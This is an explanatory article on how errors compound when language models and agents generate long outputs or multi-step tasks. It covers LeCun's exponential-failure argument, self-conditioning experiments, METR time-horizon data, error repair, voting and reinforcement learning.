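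The test videos were 20 chunks long, the same length as in training, because the recordings last only about 20 seconds. The results therefore don't show how fast the model drifts beyond that length. *HorizonDrive* includes longer videos but reports no measurements for them. The scores compare simulated roads with real ones, but they don't test whether a driving program that does well in the simulator also does well on the road.

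## Language models on long texts and tasks

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time from its own earlier output, much as a learned driving simulator generates a road. In the first stage of training, it predicts each token of a real text from the true tokens before it, so this stage rewards static accuracy. When the model writes an answer, it adds each token it has chosen to its input and then predicts the next. This is a rollout whose state is the whole text so far.

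Suppose a model adds up a column of numbers and writes a subtotal of 47 instead of 46. In training, the next input would contain the correct 46, but in a rollout it contains 47, so every later subtotal is one too high even if the model makes no further mistake. By 2015 researchers called this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Ranzato and colleagues proposed to reduce it with reinforcement learning. The idea was to expose the model to its own mistakes in training so that it learned to correct them.

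### The argument that long answers must fail

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in a set of slides that language models of this kind are "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and nothing afterwards can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, the probability is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. The same formula applies to a task with n steps. Solving it for n gives the length at which a model with accuracy p = 1 − e per step still succeeds with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p):

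| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a one-step benchmark, but it lets a model finish tasks ten times as long.

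LeCun's argument assumes that errors are independent of one another, equally likely at every step, and permanent. He called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but doubts that errors are independent and permanent in systems that check their work.

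It is also hard to measure e with an ordinary one-step test on text, because the test penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the token a person wrote, even though many other tokens may be just as acceptable. The argument fits tasks with one right answer at each step better than it fits an essay.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task of that kind. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan and no outside knowledge. All but the two smallest of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant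 accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. This measures one-step errors at the states the rollout visits. Accuracy fell as the turns went on, so the error rate was not constant.

To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate because the text was long. But the more errors the history contained, the worse every model did, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.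 Errors are therefore not independent, and their dependence makes LeCun's conclusion more pessimistic.

Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even when the researchers prompted models to reason step by step before each answer. Only the Qwen3 versions that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning avoided this, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may lead a model to try to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. Part of the benefit may also come from ignoring old mistakes, since these versions did not refer back to earlier answers in their reasoning, and removing the history also helped models without reasoning.

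In another test, models received all the words at once and could reason before giving the total. The longest list on which a model was right at least 80% of the time had 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy would be 99.99% per word and Gemini's 99.8%. On a one-step test with 1,000 questions, Gemini would make about two mistakes and GPT-5 probably none. That difference is easy to miss, yet GPT-5's longest list was 18 times as long as Gemini's. These are 2025 models on an artificial task, and the additions could in principle run in parallel, so the figures do not carry over to other long tasks.

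### Failures per minute of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer and more varied tasks, mostly in software engineering. It times skilled people on each task, lets an AI agent try the task several times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. Unlike a forecast horizon, which counts periods ahead, it measures task difficulty in hours of human work.

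Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fit a constant failure rate per minute of the time a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. A constant failure rate also implies that the 80% time horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise, and took the pattern as a hint that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

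Newer models depart further from the prediction. The first two columns of figures below come from METR's data, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists them:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 23% |
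| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 18% |

The estimates are uncertain, but all six ratios are well below 32%. Success falls early and then declines more slowly than a constant failure rate implies. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since changed position and now believes that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

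Zhao shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion either, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour, the other half have a rate of 1 per hour, and both rates stay constant. The average success rate is then 64% for one-hour tasks, 34% for four-hour tasks and 22% for eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gives 64% at one hour would give only 3% at eight. The failure rate seems to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Zhao proves that, with METR's type of curve, any ratio below 25% is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

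Repeated attempts confirm that some tasks are much harder for a model than others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Most failures therefore happen because the task requires something the model cannot do, and the model may also succeed at longer tasks of a kind it can do.

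The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. If AI systems failed at a constant rate per human minute, the 30-minute tasks would have been much harder. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily.

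### The same steps inside a longer task

To measure how failure rates change within a task, Zhao used chains of calculations in which each value comes from multiplying the previous one by a number, then adding another. Qwen3-8B received the starting value and the lists of numbers to multiply by and add, and had to work out either 24 or 48 values. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model reasoned before answering and attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one.

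The result held in three further experiments, including one with another model, gpt-oss-20b. That model's accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps instead of 48. Simple compounding assumes a constant error rate per step, so it does not account for steps that a model can do becoming harder in a longer task.

Feedback is not the main reason accuracy falls. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only 24 values, most of the loss remained, so the extra numbers in the prompt caused most of it. For gpt-oss-20b, the extra numbers explained about half of the loss. Accuracy on the early steps also fell, though by only 3.6 points, when the calculations were independent and no error could pass from one to the next.

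The failure rate was also higher in the second half of the long chain. If the rate were steady, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower than that on average. When the model instead received the true 24th value and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate dropped back to the level of a short task. This restart resembles a rolling-origin forecast, but it also shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the corrected value may not fully explain the improvement.

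### Finding and repairing errors

The assumption that no error can be undone matters most for very long tasks. Suppose again that a model makes an error at 1% of steps, but now has a probability r of repairing it at each later step. The share of attempts that are correct after n steps is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

| Chance of repair per step | Correct after 100 steps | Correct after 1,000 steps |
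|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If a model has any chance of repairing its errors, its success rate levels off as the task gets longer instead of falling to zero, just as errors stop growing in a simulation with an amplification factor below 1.

Unlike a numerical simulator, a language model can sometimes find and correct its own errors. A weather model that has drifted for ten days has no record of the true weather, so it cannot find its own error. A language model adding up a column still has the column in its input, so it can add again, replace 47 with 46, and continue with no error left, because a sum is either exactly right or wrong. A programming agent can also run its code and read the error message, which is new information from outside, like a fresh observation in a weather forecast.

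*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. For each move, the system sampled at least three answers and chose among them by vote. It also succeeded when it simply chose the first move to receive three votes.

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a model that samples one answer per move will make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. If it instead samples until one answer has three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 100 million, even if all the wrong answers agree, and the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. This requires the sampled answers to fail independently. A few moves needed far more votes than the others, so the error rate varied between moves. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly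 increased the length of the tasks models could complete.

The puzzle also suits voting because every move has one right answer and the samples can be compared exactly. If the samples share a misunderstanding, voting will pick the wrong answer. Asking a model to check its own work has the same weakness, and Sinha and colleagues found that it did not fully remove self-conditioning. An agent cannot repair some errors even after finding them, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

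### Training on whole tasks

LeCun's argument describes a model fitted only to predict the next token. Most current models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes a complete attempt at a task, running on its own output.
2. A program checks the result, for example by comparing a final number or testing code.
3. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

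When training scores only the final answer, a model earns the same reward for making a mistake, correcting it and answering correctly as for a flawless attempt. The training therefore includes states that the model's own errors produce, as multi-step training does for weather models. Unlike weather training, it does not require every intermediate step to match a recording.

There is good but indirect evidence that training models to reason with reinforcement learning helps. DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers at once without writing out its reasoning, while R1, a version trained this way, could add more than 100. Writing out their reasoning also helped the models without this training, so only part of the gain comes from it. Zhao's two models both reason before answering, but they still did worse on the same steps when the task was longer.

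Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable check of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that it has improved coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. When nobody can quickly tell whether a step was wrong, neither training nor voting can easily remove errors.

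### Task lengths in 2026

The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. The best 50% time horizon rose from 59 minutes in early 2025 to about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR changed its tasks in between. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

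In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make every time horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but would change how fast the horizons double by less than 10%. The growth rate of the horizons is therefore much better established than their length.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability. The model still sometimes misread detailed instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR judged it unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. When asked to design new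 AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

Agents also do worse on ordinary work than their time horizons suggest. At OpenAI, they completed 46% of the research tasks delegated by staff that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On METR's tasks, the older GPT-5.4 succeeds half the time when the task would take a person 5.7 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the commentator Ramez Naam, compares extrapolations of METR's curve with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated 80% time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

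Part of that gap comes from extrapolating the curve beyond METR's measurements, and part comes from the tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while real work often has neither. Models with high benchmark scores can still fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results.
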